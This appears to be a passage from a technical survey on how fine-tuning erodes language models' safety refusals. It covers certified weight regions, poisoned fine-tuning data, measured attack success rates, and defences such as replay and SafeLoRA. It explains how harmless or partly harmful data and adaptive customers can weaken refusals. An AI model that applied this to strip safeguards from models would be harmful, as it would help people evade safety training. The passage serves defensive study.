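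They do this by limiting the weights instead of the data. Before fine-tuning, they compute a region around the current weights where every setting meets the requirement on the old task. They then run any training algorithm and move the weights to the nearest point in the region, either at the end or after each training step. With several old tasks, the weights have to stay in the overlap of their regions.

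Any such guarantee must hold for the opposed task too, so by the inequality the method must fail on that task. In the one-example linear model, suppose the region contains all weights whose score on the safety input is within $\varepsilon$ of the target 1. Training on the opposed task then ends at a score of $1-\varepsilon$, with a loss of $\varepsilon^2$ on the safety data and $(2-\varepsilon)^2$ on the opposed task. For $\varepsilon = 0.2$ these losses are 0.04 and 3.24, the same as with a penalty of 9. Accordingly, the definition of a $\delta$-safe method does not require good performance on the new task, and Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues note that a method that never changes the model also satisfies it.

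The practical difficulty is finding a region of weights large enough for useful learning. The method mostly uses boxes, which give each weight a lowest and a highest allowed value. To check a box, it passes these ranges through the network layer by layer to get the lowest and highest possible output for each class. If the lowest output for the correct class exceeds the highest output for every other class, every weight setting in the box classifies that example correctly. This check takes at most four times as much computation as running the network once. The method repeatedly enlarges the box while penalizing violations of the requirement.

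Boxes can prevent a lot of harmless learning. Suppose the safety input has length 1 and spreads evenly over a million weights. To keep its score within 0.2 of the target, the box can let each weight move by at most 0.0002. Now suppose an honest customer's input is perpendicular to the safety input and equally spread out. Learning it would not harm performance on the safety data, but within the box, training can change the customer's score by at most 0.2. If the customer needs a score of 1 and starts from 0, a loss of 0.64 remains. If the two tasks use different weights, the box does not limit the customer's learning.

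Deeper networks add another source of waste. When a layer subtracts a value between 0 and 1 from itself, the result is always 0, but calculating with ranges gives anything from −1 to 1. These errors build up with depth and width, and weights in early layers contribute most to them. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues warn that the allowed ranges for early layers can become so narrow that those layers are effectively frozen.

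The guarantee concerns the expected error on new examples, but only a sample is checked, so it also needs a margin for sampling error. With $N$ examples and a measure that runs from 0 to 1, such as accuracy, a margin of $\sqrt{\ln(1/\beta)/(2N)}$ gives a confidence of $1-\beta$. For 1,000 examples and 99 per cent confidence, the margin is 4.8 percentage points, so certifying 90 per cent accuracy requires a worst-case accuracy of 94.8 per cent on the sample. Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so it has to be capped before it can be certified.

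In tests on handwritten digits, accuracy on a second pair of digits was only 0.20 when the model learned them inside the plain box. Using a small sample of the next task to choose which 82.5 per cent of the weights to freeze raised accuracy to 0.73. A hostile customer can't exploit this sample to break the guarantee, because the region still has to pass the same check on the old task. Training on two digit tasks took 43 seconds, compared with 16 for ordinary training. The paper attributes most of the extra time to computing the region, but by its own figures that step took only 13 of the 27 extra seconds.

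The tests with language models covered only a classifier of comments. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues trained a single linear layer to detect toxic comments from the frozen embeddings (numerical representations of text) of several commercial and open models. They certified this layer and updated it on five other hate-speech datasets. The layer kept a meaningful guaranteed accuracy on the first dataset, and in some cases lost a little accuracy on the new one. Certifying that a chatbot keeps refusing harmful requests would require bounding every layer that the customer's fine-tuning can change, and the box method works worst in that case.

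The certificate also covers only requests drawn from the same distribution as the sample. A customer's training might weaken refusals of unusual harmful requests while leaving refusals of typical ones intact.

*Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) instead uses randomized smoothing to guarantee that a model keeps its capabilities if fine-tuning moves the weights no more than a certain distance. The method adds random noise to the weights and measures the average performance of the noisy models, which changes only slightly when the centre of the noise moves a short way. For noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ in each weight, the standard bound guarantees that an average success rate of 99 per cent stays above 90 per cent after a move of length $\sigma$, but only above 25 per cent after a move of length $3\sigma$. In a model with a million weights, the noise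 is about a thousand times as long as a move of length $\sigma$, so the model must tolerate random changes far larger than the hostile changes that the certificate allows.

Either kind of certificate holds only while the weights stay inside the certified region. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues suggest that, with their certificate, a publisher could let outside users fine-tune a model safely, even one with open weights. A provider that runs the fine-tuning can enforce the limit, but users who have downloaded the weights can ignore it.

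## Experiments on safety loss in fine-tuned language models

In the linear theory, forgetting depends on the similarity, order and number of the tasks. Experiments on language models can test whether the same variables affect refusals. Researchers usually measure safety by the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful test requests that a model complies with, as judged by another model. ASR depends only on whether the model complied, whereas a squared loss also depends on how far its scores moved, so the theory can predict trends in ASR but not its value. The studies below use different test requests and judges, so their figures are comparable only within a study. All of them use open models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, much smaller than the leading commercial models.

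### Harmless data that conflict with safety training

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on 100 examples from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions and answers. They started from the published version of each model and from two versions with extra safety training, one on 256 examples and the other on about 10,000. Before fine-tuning, the published versions complied with 6 to 7 per cent of the harmful requests in the HEx-PHI benchmark, and the others complied with none. Afterwards, all six versions complied with 60 to 86 per cent.

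A common explanation is gradient conflict, in which some harmless examples push the weights in directions that weaken refusals. If that were the whole explanation, developers could avoid the damage by training only on examples without conflicting gradients, just as perpendicular gradients cause no forgetting in a wide network. Guo and colleagues tested this on Llama with the 100 Alpaca examples that conflicted least under two published rankings. The ranking by He and colleagues (2024) compares each example's gradient with that of harmful training data, while the one by Guan and colleagues (2025) identifies outliers among harmless examples. The table gives the ASR after fine-tuning, in per cent.

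| Extra safety training | 100 random examples | Least conflict, He and colleagues' ranking | Least conflict, Guan and colleagues' ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 76.2 | 52.7 | 66.7 |
| 256 examples | 83.0 | 54.2 | 61.8 |
| about 10,000 examples | 63.4 | 54.6 | 70.6 |

Choosing the least conflicting examples instead of random ones lowered ASR by 9 to 29 points in five of the six comparisons, but never below 52 per cent. In the sixth, it raised ASR by 7 points, although the paper describes the same overall trend for both rankings. Guo and colleagues conclude that conflict changes how much safety a model loses, but that ordinary fine-tuning is enough to cause a large loss. Their introduction goes too far in calling the damage from random and low-conflict examples comparable, since a fall from 83 to 54 per cent is substantial. They give no figures for the most conflicting examples in this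 comparison, so the full effect of conflict could be larger.

The result is less at odds with the theory than it seems. The ranking by He and colleagues compares each example with a single reference gradient, but a model's refusals may depend on many directions. Suppose a linear model assigns refusal scores to ten harmful requests with perpendicular inputs, and the reference gradient weights all ten equally. A weight change that raises one request's score and lowers another's by the same amount is perpendicular to the reference gradient, yet the model may start to comply with the request whose score fell. The ranking also uses gradients from the start of training, and under the quartic law of Springer and colleagues, the weights can drift into sensitive directions later.

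### Similarity between datasets

Hsiung and colleagues (2025) link the loss of safety to similarity between the alignment data and the fine-tuning data, according to *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). This is consistent with the results on gradient conflict, because similar data may do more damage even if dissimilar data also do a lot. But in the linear theory, the effect of similarity depends on whether the tasks are opposed or compatible, and a measure that compares only the inputs can't distinguish the two.

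How much safety a model loses depends on the fine-tuning task. Alssum and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B safety training on 10,000 examples and then fine-tuned it on one of three harmless tasks. The ASR, averaged over three sets of harmful requests, was 66.0 per cent after school mathematics problems, 46.4 per cent after Python programming and 6.2 per cent after classifying the sentiment of film reviews. They did not measure how similar the tasks were to the safety data, so the theory cannot be used to predict the ranking.

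### How far the weights move

In the linear theory, the loss on the safety data can't exceed the squared length of the weight change, so data that the model can fit with a small change can't do much harm. Language models show a similar pattern. When Guo and colleagues fine-tuned the published Llama model on 100 Alpaca examples, ASR was 2.4 per cent with LoRA and 75.4 per cent when they trained all the weights. They attribute the difference to LoRA's limit on how far the weights can move in safety-sensitive directions. After 5,000 examples, ASR was 44.8 per cent with LoRA and 71.2 per cent with full training, so the protection weakens as training continues.

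In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) choose training examples by gradient size, which can be measured without safety data. An example's gradient is large when the model's current answer is far from the desired one. In each batch, the method keeps the 20% of examples whose gradients are closest to the median size.

They tested it on three models with four tasks in sequence: general instructions, school mathematics, medical questions and reading comprehension. The next table gives the ASR on AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, averaged over the four stages. It includes two continual-learning methods, elastic weight consolidation and O-LoRA, the latter of which learns each task in a separate subspace.

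| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All examples | 36.7 | 44.2 | 16.6 |
| Random selection | 31.1 | 31.9 | 11.8 |
| Moderate gradients | 10.2 | 18.3 | 6.0 |
| Smallest gradients | 8.4 | 13.3 | 3.0 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 17.4 | 40.2 | 14.1 |
| O-LoRA | 16.5 | 23.3 | 6.8 |

Random selection also lowered ASR, so part of the improvement probably comes from training on less data. This could account for almost half of the improvement on Llama. Selecting the examples with the smallest gradients preserved refusals best, but it lowered average task performance by 0.8 to 1.9 points compared with selecting those with moderate gradients. The model already answers the smallest-gradient examples almost as desired, so it learns little from them. Limiting the size of each update helped much less, with an ASR of 31.2 per cent on Qwen2.5.

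The ASR varied a lot between stages, with a standard deviation of 22.5 points for ordinary training on Llama. According to the text, elastic weight consolidation worsened Llama's safety, but it lowered ASR by 4 points on AdvBench. On HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, it raised ASR slightly, from 27.8 to 31.0 per cent, while moderate gradients lowered it to 5.0 per cent.

Answer length complicates the interpretation. Bach and colleagues found that answers in the examples with the largest gradients averaged only 11.5 tokens, compared with 54.6 for moderate gradients. Many of the large-gradient examples were classification or short question-answering tasks. Bach and colleagues attribute the large gradients to a mismatch between the model's usual long answers and the short ones in the data. But sentiment classification, which also requires very short answers, did the least damage in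 the experiment by Alssum and colleagues. Wang and colleagues likewise report that scores based on raw gradients tend to be higher for short answers, although short answers do not always weaken safety more.

Their own risk score corrects for this by scaling each example's update to the same length in every module. It measures how much further the update points towards a "danger" direction than towards a safety direction. The danger direction is the weight change from training the model on harmful data, and the safety direction is the weight change from safety training. To first order, and before the scaling, an update points further towards danger when the model trained on harmful data assigns a higher probability to the example's answer than the safety-trained model does. The score grades the whole dataset rather than only identifying extreme examples, and Wang and colleagues report that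 it transfers between model architectures and sizes.

They also tracked the weights of Qwen3-8B while it trained on 5,000 harmless examples. The weights drifted steadily along the danger direction and hardly at all along the safety direction. A safety score computed by a reward model fell only from about 5 to 4 during the early, fast part of the drift, then dropped below 1 after the drift had slowed. The linear model suggests one possible reason for such a delay. If a model refuses whenever its score for a request is positive, these scores can fall a long way before any answer changes, and then many answers can change at nearly the same time.

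### A pull towards earlier behaviour

To explain why harmless training would move a model towards complying with harmful requests, Bach and colleagues draw on Ji and colleagues (2024), who compare a language model to an elastic material. In this account, every dataset the model has learned from pulls on it in proportion to the dataset's size times the change in the model's divergence from that dataset. Because pretraining data vastly outnumber alignment data, a model disturbed by fine-tuning should tend to return to the behaviour of the pretrained model, which had not learned to refuse.

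To test this idea, Bach and colleagues fine-tuned two models on selected fifths of Dolly, another set of ordinary instructions. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions, to measure how far the fine-tuned models' output probabilities were from those of the pretrained and aligned models.

| Model and selection | Divergence from pretrained model | Divergence from aligned model |
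|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B, largest gradients | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, moderate gradients | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, largest gradients | 0.51 | 0.14 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, moderate gradients | 0.68 | 0.06 |

Training on large gradients moved both models closer to their pretrained versions and further from their aligned ones. The Llama model still stayed much closer to its aligned version than to its pretrained one, so any reversion was partial. The attack success rate was also higher after training on the largest gradients. It was 18.4 per cent for Qwen and 15.1 per cent for Llama, compared with about 5 to 6 per cent after training on moderate gradients.

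Evidence from the weights themselves is weaker. Bach and colleagues compared the direction of each example's gradient with the direction from the aligned weights to the pretrained weights, using only the weights that alignment had changed most. In one part of Qwen's last layer, the average cosine was 0.119 for large gradients and 0.104 for moderate ones. The largest difference they highlight on Llama was also small, and middle layers showed no effect. They call this analysis preliminary. It may even be evidence for the opposite effect, because gradient descent moves the weights against the gradient, so a positive cosine, as they define it, would mean a step away from the pretrained weights.

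The elastic account also predicts that more deeply aligned models revert faster. Experiments by Guo and colleagues, which weren't designed to test this prediction, gave mixed evidence on it. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, the versions trained on 256 extra safety examples had a higher ASR than the published versions in all four combinations of model and dataset. But the versions trained on about 10,000 extra examples had a lower ASR than those trained on 256 in all four.

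In the linear theory, an opposed task can return a safety-trained model to exactly its pretrained weights, which is a special case of the pull toward the pretrained model. For other tasks, the theory predicts no general tendency to return. The result of training depends only on the current weights and the new data, so the amount of pretraining data has no separate influence.

### What remains after refusals disappear

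Guo and colleagues propose that fine-tuning leaves a model's recognition of harmful requests largely intact but disrupts the process that turns this recognition into a refusal. They decoded the model's internal state after each layer and compared the scores of typical refusal words with those of typical compliance words. After fine-tuning, the scores of refusal words still rose through the later layers, but those of compliance words rose more.

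They also used the Fisher information matrix to measure how sharply the model's answers depend on its weights. On safety examples, the most sensitive direction in each block of weights accounted for 49 per cent of the measured sensitivity on average, compared with 27 per cent on science questions. Safety training made the model less sensitive overall. Fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples then increased the largest sensitivity in the last layer's output weights by a factor of 11.2 for safety and 1.2 for science questions.

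One experiment tested whether the last layer causes the loss of safety by replacing its activations in the fine-tuned model with the safe model's activations for the same request. This restored 96.9 per cent of the difference between refusal and compliance scores. The result is weak evidence that the last layer is the cause, because only a normalization step and the conversion to word scores come after it, so copying its output also transfers the effects of all earlier layers.

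How easily the model recovers is better evidence that it retains much of what it needs to refuse after fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, training on ten safety examples brought the attack success rate (ASR) back to zero. After fine-tuning on 5,000 harmless examples, 50 safety examples were enough. Without retraining, starting each answer with an apology lowered ASR from 85.7 to 34.9 per cent in the Llama version with 256 extra safety examples, and from 59.6 to 2.1 per cent in the version with about 10,000.

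If harmful requests have similar inputs, the linear model offers a simple explanation for why refusals would be easy to lose and easy to restore. The previous section showed that reversing the answer to one request could then make a model comply with many others. By the same arithmetic, one refusal example can raise the scores of many requests.

Fine-tuning also harmed other abilities. The published Llama model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, fell from 68.6 to 55.0 per cent after fine-tuning on 100 examples. After 5,000 it was 28.0 per cent, close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four options. The paper calls this damage mild, which fits small fine-tuning runs much better than large ones.

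### The order of three harmless tasks

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado provide the most direct test of task order. They used three tasks, with 5,000 examples each: code generation, summarizing German news and answering science questions. They trained Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B with LoRA in all six possible orders and measured ASR on 240 HarmBench requests. Before fine-tuning, ASR was 52.1 per cent for Mistral and 5.8 per cent for Llama. The table groups the final ASR by the last task, with one figure for each order of the other two.

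| Last task | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Science questions | 43.3 and 52.1 | 76.2 and 74.6 |
| Summarization | 33.8 and 27.9 | 73.8 and 62.5 |
| Code | 19.6 and 24.6 | 57.9 and 67.1 |

Every task order left both models less safe than before fine-tuning. The last task accounts for about 91 per cent of the variance between orders on Llama and 61 per cent on Mistral. With six orders in three groups by last task, chance would produce about 40 per cent on average, so the figure for Mistral is only suggestive. The differences between orders do not look like noise, though, since repeating one order with three random seeds gave a standard deviation of 1.3 points on Mistral and 2.5 on Llama.

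The last task's strong influence agrees with the formula for tasks with different teachers, where the most recent teacher has the largest coefficient. But the formula also assigns each task a fixed distance from the safety data, so a task that does little harm when it comes first should also do little harm when it comes last. This prediction fails on Llama, where science questions raised ASR by only 4.6 points as the first task, much less than code or summarization did, but by 12.9 and 21.7 points as the last task.

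Code did the opposite, raising ASR on Llama by 24.6 points when it came first but lowering ASR on both models, by up to 15 points, in both orders that ended with it. The effect of a task therefore depends on what the model has learned before. The formula assumes random inputs, which rules out such dependence on shared features. A linear model whose tasks share input directions could behave this way, because the weight change a task requires depends on the weights left by earlier tasks.

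### More tasks and more data

In the same experiments, the first task caused well over half of the total rise in ASR in both models, and the later tasks added less, or nothing. Averaged over the six orders, Llama's ASR was 5.8 per cent before fine-tuning, 23.2 after one task, 29.7 after two and 33.5 after three. Mistral's was 52.1, 64.3, 70.8 and 68.7 at the same points. Shan and colleagues found a similar levelling-off in their theory of wide networks.

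Dividing one task into parts had no consistent effect on ASR. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado split 5,000 code examples into three consecutive tasks. Llama's final ASR was 28.7 per cent, compared with 30.4 per cent after a single task with 5,000 examples. Mistral's was higher after the split, at 69.6 per cent compared with 59.2 per cent. The amount of data had little effect in the full training runs of Guo and colleagues, where 5,000 Alpaca examples produced about the same ASR as 100.

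None of these results contradicts the bounds for random orders, because in the experiments the safety data come first and never return.

### What replay preserves

Replay nearly removed the effect of task order. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado added 500 examples to every task, 350 of them harmful requests paired with refusals and 150 harmless requests paired with helpful answers. They compared supervised replay, which trains the model on the written answers, with distillation, which trains it to reproduce the original model's outputs on those examples. When they combined the two methods, the final ASR across the six orders ranged from 0.8 to 2.1 per cent on Llama and from 6.2 to 8.8 per cent on Mistral.

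A model that refuses everything would also have a low ASR, so the researchers measured how often the models refused harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. The table shows averages over three of the orders, in per cent.

| Training | Llama ASR | Llama refusals of harmless requests | Mistral ASR | Mistral refusals of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 5.8 | 72.4 | 52.1 | 13.0 |
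| No replay | 38.3 | 11.1 | 69.6 | 3.9 |
| Supervised replay | 1.2 | 77.2 | 1.0 | 66.4 |
| Distillation | 4.9 | 74.9 | 46.7 | 18.1 |
| Both | 1.4 | 72.3 | 7.1 | 60.5 |

Distillation keeps a model close to its original behaviour, whether or not that behaviour was safe. It preserved Llama's refusals, but also much of Mistral's willingness to comply with harmful requests. Supervised replay made both models refuse almost every harmful request, but Mistral also refused two thirds of the harmless ones. A replay buffer with equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests reduced Mistral's refusals of harmless requests by 11 to 15 points in two task orders, while its attack success rate rose by 1 to 6 points.

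The models learned the new tasks almost as well with replay as without it. For example, Mistral's final code score was between 53.2 and 54.1 for all methods. Replay can fit both datasets only if the tasks are compatible, so the results suggest that writing code, summarizing news and answering science questions are largely compatible with refusing harmful requests, and that ordinary fine-tuning weakens refusals unnecessarily.

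The researchers also tracked an internal direction associated with refusal. On Mistral, distillation left this direction almost unchanged (cosine of 0.976 to the original). Supervised replay rotated it to a cosine of 0.718 but led to a far lower ASR. A developer who monitors only whether such a direction changes could therefore misjudge a model's safety.

Projecting the weight changes after training was less reliable than replay. SafeLoRA, which projects LoRA updates onto directions derived from alignment, lowered Llama's ASR from 38.3 to 20.3 per cent but raised its refusals of harmless requests from 11.1 to 43.7 per cent. On Mistral, SafeLoRA slightly raised ASR.

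### Mixing harmful examples into the data

Some continual-learning methods have failed on poisoned tasks, which combine ordinary data with harmful examples. Alssum and colleagues compared several of these methods on Llama-2-7B, replacing part of the mathematics data with harmful requests and compliant answers. They kept the dataset size fixed and measured the attack success rate at four shares of harmful data.

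| Method | 0% harmful | 10% harmful | 20% harmful | 30% harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0 | 76.7 | 83.3 | 84.8 |
| Dark experience replay | 0.5 | 2.3 | 3.5 | 4.8 |
| Lisa | 0 | 1.8 | 3.9 | 7.1 |
| Learning without forgetting | 2.8 | 2.7 | 55.6 | 59.9 |

Dark experience replay (DER) trains the model to reproduce the outputs that the safety-trained model gave for stored safety examples. It is the distillation method from the previous experiments, but here the original model was safe, so preserving its behaviour kept the attack success rate low. Lisa combines its weight penalty with safety data during fine-tuning. Learning without forgetting uses no safety data and instead penalizes changes in the model's internal representation of the customer's data.

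Learning without forgetting fails suddenly between 10 and 20 per cent harmful data. This resembles the replay calculation of the previous section, where a small change in the weighting can switch a model from refusing every harmful request to refusing none. The point at which the method starts to fail is uncertain, because on all three tasks the paper reports exactly the same ASR with harmless data as with 10 per cent harmful data, which could be an error.

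The provider needed little safety data. DER used 250 safety examples, compared with the 1,500 harmful examples in a dataset of 5,000 that is 30 per cent harmful. Cutting the safety examples to 50 raised ASR from 2.3 to 3.5 per cent when 10 per cent of the data was harmful. DER also reduced ASR from 83.7 to 7.1 per cent on Mistral-7B and from 78.8 to 4.0 per cent on Gemma-2B. The main side effect was again over-refusal. After the mathematics task with 10 per cent harmful data, the model refused 14.4 per cent of harmless but suspicious-looking requests, compared with 1.3 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning.

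Other methods did well only when the data were harmless. A-GEM, which stores safety examples and removes the part of each update that would raise their average loss, had an ASR of 0.9 per cent after fine-tuning on mathematics. This rose to 16.6 per cent when 10 per cent of the data were harmful. A-GEM protects only one average direction at a time, as does a ranking based on a single reference gradient. Alssum and colleagues attribute the failure to the direct conflict between safety training and harmful data. After fine-tuning on sentiment classification with 10 per cent harmful data, SafeLoRA had an ASR of 72.4 per cent, only slightly below the 78.3 per cent with no defence.

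Elastic weight consolidation had trouble preserving safety even with harmless data, with an attack success rate of 44.8 per cent on mathematics. It assigns a separate importance value to each weight. If safety depends on combinations of many weights, as the concentrated sensitivities measured by Guo and colleagues might suggest, this penalty can't preserve those combinations without also restricting many individual weights.

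DER's low ASR doesn't violate the impossibility inequality, under which a model can't learn both refusals and compliant answers to the same requests. At the 30 per cent share, the model solved 20.6 per cent of the mathematics problems, compared with 21.4 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning. It probably learned the harmless part of the data but not the harmful part. This is an inference, because the researchers measured compliance on separate test requests, not how well the model had fitted the harmful examples.

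None of these studies tested a defence on a fully opposed task, in which every example pairs a harmful request with a compliant answer. Alssum and colleagues used the largest share of harmful examples, 30 per cent. Wang and colleagues trained models on harmful data alone, but they used the resulting weights as a reference for measuring drift.

None of these experiments included an attacker who adapts to the defence. Alssum and colleagues took their harmful examples from an existing public dataset, independently of the method under test. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado used only harmless fine-tuning data, and they acknowledge that their fixed test requests do not establish robustness to adaptive attacks. The ASR of 4.8 per cent under DER therefore applies to one fixed mixture of data, and a customer who chose the data with the defence in mind might achieve a higher ASR.
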